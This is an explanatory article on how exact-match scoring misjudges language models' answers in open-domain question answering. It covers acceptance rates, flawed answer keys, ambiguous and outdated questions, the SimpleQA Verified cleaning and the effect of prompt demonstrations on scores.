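With 64 demonstrations, InstructGPT ranked eleventh out of 12 on exact match but first after human marking, while EviGen dropped from third to eighth. Exact match rejected far more of InstructGPT's correct answers when the model was given no demonstrations. Kamalloo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between exact match and human marking it was 0.23, which means they put only about six in ten pairs of systems in the same order, compared with five in ten by chance. Token F1 agreed slightly better with human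 marking, at 0.37, but it still placed InstructGPT with demonstrations (50.5) below DPR (52.3).

DPR, the retrieval system that Karpukhin and colleagues built in 2020, has the highest acceptance rate of the 12. It is also the only one of the 12 that always copies its answer from a passage, the kind of system exact match was designed for. But copying doesn't guarantee a high rate, since NAVER RDR also copies its answers and had the lowest rate in the contest.

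### Why correct answers fail

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected. Half of them (50.3%) meant the same as a gold answer. This group includes:

- answers with a word or two more or less than the gold answer, such as "citizens" for "ordinary citizens" (11.4% of all 493);
- answers inside a longer explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995" (10.1%);
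- different names for the same person or thing, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar" (9.3%).

List questions, which have more correct answers than the key contains, made up another 20.6%. For instance, the Postal Service is a correct answer to a request for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, but it isn't in the key. In 15.0% of cases, the answer was more or less specific than the gold answer. Either "1960" or "July 4, 1960" could answer when the 50th star was added to the American flag, and either "Orlando" or "Camping World Stadium" could answer where the Citrus Bowl takes place. Kamalloo and colleagues attributed about 14% to ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers.

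The earlier studies found a similar breakdown of causes. Half of T5's 40 wrongly rejected answers differed from the gold answer only in phrasing. Min and colleagues examined 50 questions on which raters had overruled the program. Among those with a "definitely correct" answer, 60% of the system's answers were equivalent to the gold one ("about 930 BCE" for "around 930 BCE"), 14% differed in level of detail, and 20% involved unclear references to a person or event.

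Better text clean-up could therefore recover at most about half of the rejected answers, and probably fewer, because no clean-up rule would expand the "B." in "B. R. Ambedkar" to "Bhimrao". Accepting the others would take a longer answer key or a marker who understands the question. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their experiment with 444 questions from a 2002 contest whose gold answers are regular expressions, patterns that can match many spellings and word orders. Scores averaged 9.9 points lower than with human marking, compared with about 24 points lower on NQ-Open. The patterns may not account for the whole improvement, because the questions were different and only seven of the 12 systems took part. The ranking also stayed the same, except that the two versions of InstructGPT changed places.

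### What counts as correct

Human raters sometimes disagree too. In the contest, pairs of raters agreed 86% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct. For the question "who has the most superbowl rings", the three raters gave three different labels to the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is right if the question is about teams. Two of the three called "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings than he does.

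The marking instructions matter even more than the raters. For the same answers, MS UnitedQA scores 65.8 if only definitely correct answers count and 78.1 if possibly correct ones count too. Including the possibly correct answers lowers its acceptance rate from 82% to 69%. Kamalloo and colleagues were lenient in some respects, treating "the 16th century" and "1524" as equivalent. An acceptance rate therefore depends on the standard of correctness used, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

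### A simple error model

A short formula connects the observed score with the true one. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly, *s* the acceptance rate, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the scoring method accepts by mistake. The observed score *E* is then

$$E = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

The first term counts the correct answers that pass, and the second the wrong ones that do. Solving for the true accuracy gives

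$$a = \frac{E - f}{s - f}$$

For exact match, *f* is usually close to zero, so the observed score is roughly *s* times the true score. The acceptance rates in the tables are therefore the observed score divided by the true score, which gives 45.9 ÷ 58.8 = 0.78 for DPR and 33.9 ÷ 75.8 = 0.45 for InstructGPT with demonstrations.

Suppose two models have the same *s* and the same *f*. The formula then gives

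$$E_1 - E_2 = (s - f)(a_1 - a_2)$$

If exact match rejects the same share of each model's correct answers, it preserves the models' ranking but shrinks the gaps between them. For example, if it accepts 78% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.8 points.

If the acceptance rates differ, the less accurate model can score higher. When *f* is zero, this happens whenever the ratio of its acceptance rate to the other model's is larger than the ratio of the other model's accuracy to its own. InstructGPT answered 1.29 times as many questions correctly as DPR, but the program was 1.75 times as likely to accept a correct answer from DPR. With DPR's acceptance rate, InstructGPT would have scored about 59, higher than any other system's EM score.

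The same EM score can therefore correspond to very different true accuracies. A score of 40 corresponds to a true accuracy of 51% if *s* is 0.78, and of 89% if *s* is 0.45. A model can also gain many points without getting more questions right, by writing its answers more like the gold answers. If true accuracy stays at 75.8%, raising *s* from 0.45 to 0.78 lifts the score from 34 to 59.

In practice *s* depends on the questions, the answer key, the prompt and the extraction rule as well as the model, so a rate from one set-up can't simply be used to correct a score from another. To use the formula on a new result, someone has to mark at least a sample of the answers by hand.

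### Does a longer answer key help?

TriviaQA lists many accepted aliases for each answer and Natural Questions very few, so exact match should reject fewer correct answers on TriviaQA. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) marked the answers of the same five systems on both sets. DPR+FiD retrieves passages with one model, DPR, and writes an answer from them with another, FiD. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 answered from memory, and Bing Chat could search the web. The researchers dropped questions whose answers change over time or whose gold answers were badly garbled, leaving 3,020 from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA.

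Only DPR+FiD faced true exact match. The other four wrote long answers, so Wang and colleagues used containment match for them.

| System | Natural Questions: program | People | Acceptance rate | TriviaQA: program | People | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD (exact match) | 59.2 | 68.9 | 85% | 73.5 | 81.5 | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 77% | 71.0 | 78.4 | 90% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76% | 76.7 | 84.5 | 91% |
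| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 78% | 82.1 | 90.2 | 91% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 80% | 81.6 | 89.6 | 90% |

The program's scores were 10 to 17 points below the human ones on Natural Questions, and 7 to 8 points below on TriviaQA. (Another table in the same paper gives different human scores, but these contradict the paper's own accuracy, precision and recall figures, and the ones above agree with them.)

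The two halves of the table also illustrate the error model. On TriviaQA, the five systems have almost identical acceptance rates, and the program ranks them exactly as people do. On Natural Questions, DPR+FiD has a clearly higher acceptance rate, and the program ranks it above ChatGPT-3.5, even though people scored ChatGPT-3.5 four points higher.

The aliases probably explain part of the difference between the sets, but the type of question may also matter. Quiz questions usually have one definite answer, while Google queries are often vague. People, who don't need aliases, also agreed with each other more on TriviaQA. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, pairs of annotators reached 97 to 100 on TriviaQA and 86 to 92 on Natural Questions. Comparing two different question sets can't separate these explanations. A direct test would be to delete TriviaQA's aliases, keep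 one gold answer per question, and run the program again on the same outputs.

Aliases also help little when a model answers in sentences. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had people mark nine models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The models were base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, plus GPT-4 Turbo. Each prompt contained five demonstrations, and the post-trained models also received an instruction to be brief. Human markers agreed with their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Exact match agreed with people about 26 percentage points less often, and its agreement varied more across models than that of any other scoring method in the study. The only difference the paper says its version of exact match ignored was capitalization, which made it stricter than TriviaQA's own program.

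Containment match also marked many individual answers differently from people, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Its mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the models, so they hardly affected the order.

### Wrong answers that pass

Most of these studies could not have found false acceptances. Roberts and colleagues looked only at rejected answers. Kamalloo and colleagues added answers to the key and removed none, so an answer that had matched before still matched, even if the annotators thought it was wrong. *f* is therefore zero in their data because of the study's design.

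Wang and colleagues measured false acceptances. Of the answers from DPR+FiD that passed exact match, people rejected 0.4% on Natural Questions, about seven answers, and none on TriviaQA. Containment match produced more false acceptances. For ChatGPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, it accepted 57.9 of every 100 answers, and 4% of those were wrong, which is about 2.3 false acceptances. People judged 27 of every 100 answers wrong, so *f*, the share of wrong answers that were accepted, was about 9%. It was about 10% for Bing Chat on TriviaQA and below 1% for ChatGPT-4 on Natural Questions. A typical falsely accepted answer mentions the gold answer but denies that it is correct.

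If exact match accepts 10% of wrong answers (*f* = 0.1), this has little effect on a strong model's score, because the model gives few wrong answers, but it can greatly inflate a weak model's. Suppose a model answers 10% of the questions correctly and exact match accepts 80% of those correct answers (*s* = 0.8). The model would score 8 points from correct answers and 9 from wrong ones.

The 0.4% figure for exact match is almost no guide to how often exact match rewards a false statement, because the annotators followed the answer key even where it had a fact wrong. The gold answer to whether *Star Wars* was a book or a movie first is "film". The researchers list this as a factual error, but a system that answered "film" was still counted as correct. An answer identical to the gold answer could therefore hardly ever count as a false acceptance. How often exact match rewards a false statement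 depends mainly on how many gold answers are wrong.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The systems in the 2023 studies are long out of date, but newer studies have found similar problems. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that even on reading tests, where systems take their answers from a passage, exact match and token F1 followed human judgement less closely than any of three grader models did.

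The largest re-marking effort so far is *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 28 model configurations, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on about 6,000 riddles in 51 languages. Native speakers marked 68,067 different answers. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The expected answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. Exact match rejects "Schicksalstag der Deutschen", but a native speaker marked it correct.

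Exact match accepted an average of 53% of the correct answers. People marked some of the answers, and two grader models marked most of the rest. This marking raised the scores of all but one model by between 64% and 166%, which means that exact match had accepted between 61% and 38% of those models' correct answers. The remaining model was very small and had too few exact matches for its figure to mean much. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning moved from fifth place to third under this marking.

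Weaker models generally had lower acceptance rates here, so exact match exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, however, exact match most underrated the model with the most correct answers, so there is no general rule about which models it favours.

The 47% comes from riddles, so it is not an estimate for ordinary factual questions. A riddle has more possible answers than a plain question, but each riddle had only one reference answer, and the program ignored capitals but didn't remove articles or punctuation. On the other hand, the markers were stricter than Kamalloo's in one respect, because they counted an answer at the wrong level of detail as only partly correct. Nguyen and colleagues also accepted all exact matches without checking them, so their study doesn't measure false acceptances either.

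### Effects on other research

Marking errors can also mislead researchers who use right-or-wrong labels in other work, such as hallucination detection. A hallucination detector predicts from a model's behaviour whether its answer is false. It might use the probability the model assigned to the words in its answer, or how much the answer changes when the model answers again. To compare detectors, researchers need to know which answers were false, and they often use string matching to determine this.

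The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are related to the detector's scores. Unrelated errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any detector. If the labels and the detector share a bias, however, some detectors look better or worse than they are.

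Answer length can bias evaluations of methods for detecting wrong answers. Word-overlap scores tend to be low for long answers, even correct ones, because the extra words count against them. Some detectors also assign long answers a higher uncertainty, since multiplying the probabilities of more words gives a smaller number. Santilli and colleagues compared eight detection methods under seven ways of marking answers, and checked the marking against human verdicts on 450 answers. Using answer length alone as a detector did well when word overlap supplied the labels, but came last when grader models supplied them.

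*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the error of ROUGE-L, a score for the words that two texts share in the same order. Following common practice, the researchers treated an answer as a hallucination if it scored below 0.3. Three people marked 200 NQ-Open answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and they agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and a grader model disagreed, so the error rate in a random sample would probably be lower.

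Detectors scored very differently when labels from a grader model replaced ROUGE-L labels. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the AUROC of a detector based on perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell from 0.852 to 0.584, not far above chance. The AUROCs of the other five detectors in that test fell by 0.07 to 0.25. For a Llama model on the same questions, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.08. With demonstrations in the prompt, the two sets of labels gave closer results for most detectors, presumably because the demonstrations made the answers shorter and more uniform.

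These experiments did not use exact match, but it has the same bias in a more extreme form, because a correct answer in a full sentence almost always fails. A detector that only notices long answers would therefore seem to work well. *The Illusion of Progress* also showed that such a bias is easy to exploit. Repeating sentences in the model's outputs, which added no information, raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

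## How reliable are the answer keys?

Some correct answers are marked wrong because the question has several good answers or because the gold answer is wrong. No matching rule can fix either problem. Kamalloo and colleagues traced about 14% of wrong rejections to these faults, and checks of the answer keys have found more of them.

### Questions with more than one reading

The NQ-Open question "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" has more than one plausible answer, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, use this example to show that an ambiguity may only become visible once someone looks up the answer. They hired online workers to find every plausible answer to 14,042 NQ-Open questions. The workers searched Wikipedia, wrote down each answer they found, and reworded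 the question as little as possible so that only that answer fitted. For the development and test questions, two workers did this separately, and a third checked their work unless they agreed exactly.

About half of the development questions and 56% of the test questions had more than one answer. In a sample of 100, the most common cause (39%) was that the question could refer to either of two events. For instance, Meredith and Derek in *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. In 23%, the question could refer to different people or things, such as the American football players Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III.

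When a question is ambiguous, a closed-book model has to guess which reading the annotators had in mind. In the test set, 44% of questions had one answer, 24% had two, 16% had three and 16% had four or more. If the key held only one answer per question, a model that knew all the answers but picked one at random would score at most 44 + 24/2 + 16/3 + 16/4, or about 65%. Real models can do better than this, because one reading is often more natural than the others and NQ-Open's key can contain several answers. According to Min and colleagues, two people's answers to the same NQ-Open test question were the same string only 49.2% of the time, largely because of ambiguity.

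How many questions count as ambiguous depends on the definition. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true on a single reading. They checked 2,000 of the AmbigQA questions by hand and set aside 321 whose answers change over time. Of the other 1,679, they moved 206 from "ambiguous" to "unambiguous" and 15 the other way, which left 414 ambiguous ones. About a third of the questions originally labeled "ambiguous" therefore did not meet their definition. One of these asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and AmbigQA's answers are a peak, a state and a country, which are all true at once. Under exact match, though, a model that names the peak is still marked wrong if the key lists only the state.

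*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that AmbigQA also omits valid readings of some ambiguous questions and lists some false answers.

A post-trained model may also respond by asking which reading the user means, which is sensible in a conversation but scores zero. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) counts such replies from three small models released in 2024. These replies made up at most 1.35% of the outputs on TriviaQA, but between 4.0% and 21.7% on PopQA, where a question may identify a person only by a name that several people share.

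### Answers that change with time or place

The correct answer to "Who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA?" changes over time. It was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014, and Stephen Curry passed Allen in December 2021. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimate that about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them. They counted a question if at least two annotators judged that its answer did.

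The answer to some questions depends on the place. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. Such questions are rare in existing datasets because annotators can't agree on a country and the question is discarded, so Zhang and Choi had to make more by deleting place names from NQ-Open questions.

They also tested a model against a key newer than its training text. BART, a closed-book model whose training text ended in February 2019, answered questions against a key that was correct as of February 2021. It scored 28.8 on 267 questions whose answers had stayed the same and 5.3 on 209 whose answers had changed. BART could hardly have known the new answers, so the low score at least reflects a real gap in its knowledge.

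An old answer key makes a new model's score misleading, because the model's up-to-date answers are marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this effect in July 2025. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, and a search system to look up the current answers. Eight models then answered the questions, and a grader model compared their answers with both the old key and the new facts. The third and fifth rows show the effect on the whole question set, calculated by multiplying the published shares.

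| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer can change | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| Of these, gold answer out of date | 37% | 24% |
| Outdated gold answers, as a share of all questions | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Of the changeable questions, current answer marked wrong | 9–20% | 10–24% |
| Points lost on the whole set | 0.2–0.4 | 1.0–2.5 |

The upper figures are probably too high. GPT-4o-mini supposedly lost marks for giving a current answer on 24.06% of the changeable Natural Questions items, almost as many as the 24.19% with outdated gold answers. But it gave the current answer to only 37% of the changeable questions overall. For both figures to be right, it would have had to know nearly every answer that had changed but only about a sixth of those that hadn't. Errors in the search or grading are a more likely explanation, since the search system was right only about 90% of the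 time in a sample of 105 questions.

Comparisons across years on Natural Questions understate progress a little, because the answer key dates from 2018. When an answer has changed since then, a 2026 model loses credit for giving the current one, while a model trained on text from 2018 can get credit for the old one. WebQuestions, which is older, has the same problem. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found that WebQSP, a later version of that set, still gives Ollanta Humala as the answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?", although he left office in 2016.

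### How much detail is enough

Most answer keys list answers at only one level of detail, usually the most specific, so a true answer such as "1960" fails against "July 4, 1960". In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) built a key with several levels of detail for 12,452 questions from the EntityQuestions dataset. They took short descriptions of the people and places involved from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write progressively vaguer answers. For the actress Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the key lists "Westcliff-on-Sea", then "Essex", then "England". In a manual check of 358 answers, all were true, but some were too vague to be useful, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

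Each answer gets two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any level (token F1 above a threshold) and 0 otherwise. Informativeness gives less credit for vaguer answers:

$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

Here *i* is the most specific level that the answer matches, counting from 1, and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" scores 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. An answer that matches no level scores 0.

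The new key alone made only a modest difference. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model from 2023, matched the most specific answer on 49.5% of questions and a vaguer one on another 5.6%. Models tend to give specific answers even when they don't know them. ChatGPT, for example, gave the economist Mark Bils's birth date as 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts, getting only the year right.

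Yona and colleagues therefore sampled several answers from the model instead and had a language model state what these had in common, which in Bils's case is "1958". With this method, accepting vaguer answers raised the score by nearly 20 points, almost all of which would have been missed when scoring with an ordinary key.

Some of those 20 points may be guesswork. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can answer "Russia" when asked where someone with a Russian-sounding name was born, without knowing anything about the person. They also found that accuracy on the ordinary key fell steeply for obscure people and things, while accuracy on the new key levelled off. The models may know a little about obscure people, or they may be guessing from the names.

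### Plain errors

Some gold answers are wrong. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* reports that WebQSP lists "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), which describes cleaning a sample of TriviaQA by hand, reports offensive messages among the gold answers and a garbled question that begins "Who first drew Mickey Mouse when ?Disney".

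Such errors seem to be uncommon in TriviaQA. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a check of 100 TriviaQA questions, in which one researcher looked up the answers. Fifty were questions that at least one saved version of the tested model had answered correctly, and all of their gold answers were right. Of the other 50, the model had been marked right on 25 and wrong on 25. Three of the questions marked wrong had incorrect gold answers. Another five of the 100 questions had keys that left out acceptable answers. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since a model rarely matches a false answer by accident. Anyone who studies only a model's failures will therefore find a higher proportion of bad keys than in the benchmark as a whole.

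In Natural Questions, Lee and colleagues corrected wrong or outdated answers for 73 of their 1,679 questions (4.3%) and added missing answers for 56 (3.3%). They had already removed the questions whose answers keep changing, so the error rate in the full set could be higher.

To check SimpleQA's answer key, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and that person disagreed with the key on 5.6% of them. OpenAI attributed half of the disagreements to the third person or the grading and half to the questions themselves, so it estimated an error rate of about 3%. This check can't detect a mistake that all three people copied from the same web page.

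### Cleaning SimpleQA

Haas and colleagues checked more thoroughly when they turned SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified. The table shows how many questions each step removed and how the score changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model. The score is SimpleQA's own F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It is unrelated to token F1.

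| Step | Removed | Left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' restrictions on AI use | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
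| Resolve conflicting sources, answers other than numbers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numbers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for some numbers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions all leading models got right | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Removing duplicates and rebalancing eliminated most of the questions but hardly changed the score. The three steps that dealt with doubtful answers removed only 145 questions but raised the same model's score from 54.0 to 58.4.

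To find doubtful answers, Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with the answers of several models that could search the web. They corrected gold answers where they could and removed questions with more than one defensible answer. They also removed numerical questions where the sources differed from the gold answer by more than 5%. Some facts may never have a settled answer. For example, the dataset for *Blind Men and the Elephant* lists both 26 and 27 August 1910 as reported birth dates for Mother Teresa.

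The 145 questions are 12% of the 1,218 that Haas and colleagues examined, four times OpenAI's estimate. The 12% probably overstates the error rate of SimpleQA as a whole, because by then they had repeatedly favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a correct response is marked wrong when the gold answer is wrong.

Accepting ranges for some numerical answers raised the score by 1.9 points without removing any questions. SimpleQA's answer to how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the revised key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Exact match can't apply such a range. Of the 201 numerical answers that Haas and colleagues classified, 96 got a margin of about 1% or 5%, while 89, mostly small counts, still had to be exact. They also corrected dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

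The cleaned set still had errors. The September 2025 version of the paper includes a sample question about the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and gives the answer as 33.7738, which is the city's longitude. The latitude is about 14 degrees south, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

### The ceiling below 100%

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong gold answer, *a* the model's true accuracy on the other questions, and *m* the share of wrong gold answers that the model happens to match. If the scoring is otherwise perfect, the observed score is

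$$E = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

A model that always gives the true answer has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so its score is 1 − *e*. If 3% of the gold answers are wrong, it scores 97%. A model can score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it trained on the same faulty web page or on the benchmark itself.

Wrong gold answers hardly matter when a model is weak. If 3 of every 100 gold answers are wrong, they account for at most 3 of the 60 failures of a model that scores 40%. For a model that scores 94%, they could account for 3 of its 6 failures, and training it further to eliminate those 3 would teach it wrong answers.

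Errors in the answer key affect comparisons between strong models most. If two models have the same true accuracy, their scores differ by *e*(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>) under the formula, which can be as large as *e*. A lead of up to 3 points could then come entirely from matching wrong answers in the key. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because models trained on similar text tend to repeat the same mistakes.

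Models' scores are often close. On SimpleQA Verified, OpenAI's o3 answered 51.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%, a difference of seven questions out of 1,000. If 1% of the gold answers are still wrong, correcting those ten could reverse the order.

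## How do demonstrations in the prompt change the score?

Demonstrations can greatly raise a model's exact-match score, even though they usually contain no information about the question being asked. The table shows two prompts that differ only in one demonstration. The one-shot prompt is the TriviaQA example in *LLaMA*, and the zero-shot prompt is the same text without the demonstration.

| Line | Zero-shot prompt | One-shot prompt |
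|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer these questions: | Answer these questions: |
| 2 | Q: The ancient city of Troy is located in what modern country? | Q: In Scotland a bothy/bothie is a? |
| 3 | A: | A: House |
| 4 | | Q: The ancient city of Troy is located in what modern country? |
| 5 | | A: |

The gold answer is "Turkey". After the zero-shot prompt, a base model might well write "Turkey", but it might also write "modern-day Turkey" or "Troy is in the north-west of Turkey". All three are correct, but only the first passes exact match. In the one-shot prompt, the answer "House" is a single word followed by a line break, so another bare noun becomes a much more likely continuation. The line break also ends the answer where the extraction rule cuts it off.

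### Results for GPT-3 and LLaMA

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with a few (64 for Natural Questions and WebQuestions). It drew the demonstrations at random from each dataset's training questions. In 2023 Meta tested LLaMA-65B, the largest of its first LLaMA models, with up to 64 demonstrations. The table gives the exact-match (EM) scores in per cent.

| Model and question set | Zero-shot | One-shot | 5-shot | Few-shot (64 for LLaMA) |
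|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | – | 71.2 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | – | 29.9 |
| GPT-3, WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | – | 41.5 |
| LLaMA-65B, TriviaQA | 68.2 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| LLaMA-65B, Natural Questions | 23.8 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 39.9 |

Adding demonstrations to the prompt raised GPT-3's score by 27 points on WebQuestions, 15 on Natural Questions and 7 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA gain may be partly due to a change of questions, because OpenAI scored the few-shot answers on the official test server and the other settings on development questions. Changing the question set also affected T5's score. Meta used the same TriviaQA questions throughout, and LLaMA-65B gained 4.8 points on them.

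The answer keys probably explain much of the difference between the sets. TriviaQA lists many aliases, so a model that names the right person or place has a good chance of a match. Natural Questions has far fewer gold answers, and their length and wording are harder to guess. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* also describes the answers in Natural Questions as more varied in form. WebQuestions takes its gold answers from a database with its own naming conventions.

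The error model from the section on misjudged answers gives a rough idea of how much wording could matter. Suppose that demonstrations changed only the wording of GPT-3's answers, so that its true accuracy *a* stayed the same, and that exact match accepted no wrong answers. Since *a* can't be lower than the few-shot score, the zero-shot acceptance rate *s*<sub>0</sub> has an upper limit:

$$s_0 = \frac{E_0}{a} \le \frac{E_0}{E_{\text{few}}}$$

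This limit is 0.90 for TriviaQA, 0.49 for Natural Questions and 0.35 for WebQuestions. Wording alone could therefore explain the WebQuestions result only if exact match rejected at least 65% of GPT-3's correct zero-shot answers. That is quite possible for a model given no example of the expected format, but we can't tell from the scores whether it happened.

On TriviaQA, most of the gain came from the first few demonstrations. The first raised LLaMA-65B's score by 3.4 points, while going from 5 to 64 added only 0.4. Once a model answers with a bare name, further demonstrations can correct little, and most of the remaining failures are probably on questions it can't answer. On Natural Questions, going from 5 to 64 still added 4.9 points, perhaps because it takes more examples to cover the different forms of its answers.

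The number of demonstrations can also change which model comes out ahead. Without demonstrations, LLaMA-33B beat the larger LLaMA-65B on Natural Questions by 24.9 to 23.8. With one, LLaMA-65B led by 31.0 to 28.3. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, scored 10.1 without demonstrations, well below the 16.8 of the smallest LLaMA model, but with 64 it was ahead by 28.2 to 26.1. (DeepMind may have used a different prompt.)

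### Better format or more knowledge?

To separate wording from knowledge, someone has to judge the answers by their meaning. Kamalloo and colleagues re-marked InstructGPT's answers to 301 NQ-Open questions this way. They ran the model once without demonstrations and once with 64 demonstrations chosen at random from the training questions. The question counts in brackets are calculated from their percentages.

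| | No demonstrations | 64 demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6 (38 questions) | 33.9 (102) | 21.3 points (64) |
| Correct according to people | 71.4 (215) | 75.8 (228) | 4.4 points (13) |
| Acceptance rate | 18% | 45% | |

The exact-match score nearly tripled, while the number of correct answers rose by only 6%. If the acceptance rate had stayed at 18%, the extra correct answers would have raised the score from 12.6 to 13.4. If accuracy had stayed at 71.4% and only the acceptance rate had risen, the score would have been 31.9. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from answers that were easier for the program to match.

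With 301 questions, the 95% margin of error on the exact-match gain is less than 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 21-point gain or the large gap between the two gains.

The sample is too small to show that the demonstrations improved accuracy. Treated as two independent samples, the human-marked scores differ by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Because both runs used the same questions, it is better to compare only those whose verdict changed. If demonstrations made no difference, about as many verdicts would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A surplus of 13 improvements would be unlikely to arise by chance if 27 answers had improved and 14 had got worse, but it could easily be chance if the figures were 47 and 34. The totals don't show which is closer.

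Even a real gain of 4 points does not necessarily mean that the model recalled more facts. Without demonstrations, InstructGPT tended to write long answers with extra details, and 47 of its 86 wrong answers contained claims that Kamalloo and colleagues could not trace to any source. Shorter answers give the model fewer chances to make false claims.

On 444 questions from the 2002 contest, human markers scored the version with demonstrations only one point higher than the version without, which also suggests that demonstrations have little effect on accuracy. The paper also lists scores of 14.6 and 29.9 for InstructGPT on the full NQ-Open set, but these are identical to GPT-3's 2020 scores. They were presumably copied, so they don't count as a second measurement of InstructGPT.

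InstructGPT is post-trained, so it already answers questions when asked, whereas a base model without demonstrations may not answer at all. Demonstrations could therefore increase a base model's true accuracy by much more than 4 points, and we can't use the InstructGPT result to estimate how much of GPT-3's or LLaMA's gain came from formatting.

### What demonstrations can convey

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) describes demonstrations as a way to specify a task, which is especially useful when the answer has to be in an unusual format. In closed-book question answering they can show:

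- how long an answer should be, and whether it should be a sentence or a name;
- how much detail to give, such as a year or a full date;
- where to stop;
- that every question gets an answer, so the model should guess if necessary.

Whether a model learns from the prompt that it can answer "none" depends on which demonstrations the tester chooses. Natural Questions and TriviaQA demonstrations always include an answer. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe their entry to a closed-book contest where nearly 20% of the items had no correct answer, such as the city where a living person died. For the types of fact that could lack an answer, they used "none" as the answer in about a third of the demonstrations, so that the model could learn that it didn't always have to name something.

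Demonstrations can also suggest things the tester didn't intend. For questions about the area of lakes and other places, Khalil and Mourad took one demonstration from each fifth of the range of sizes, because a prompt with only large lakes might push the model's answers upwards. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* warns that a model may not treat the examples as independent and may instead treat them as a sequence.

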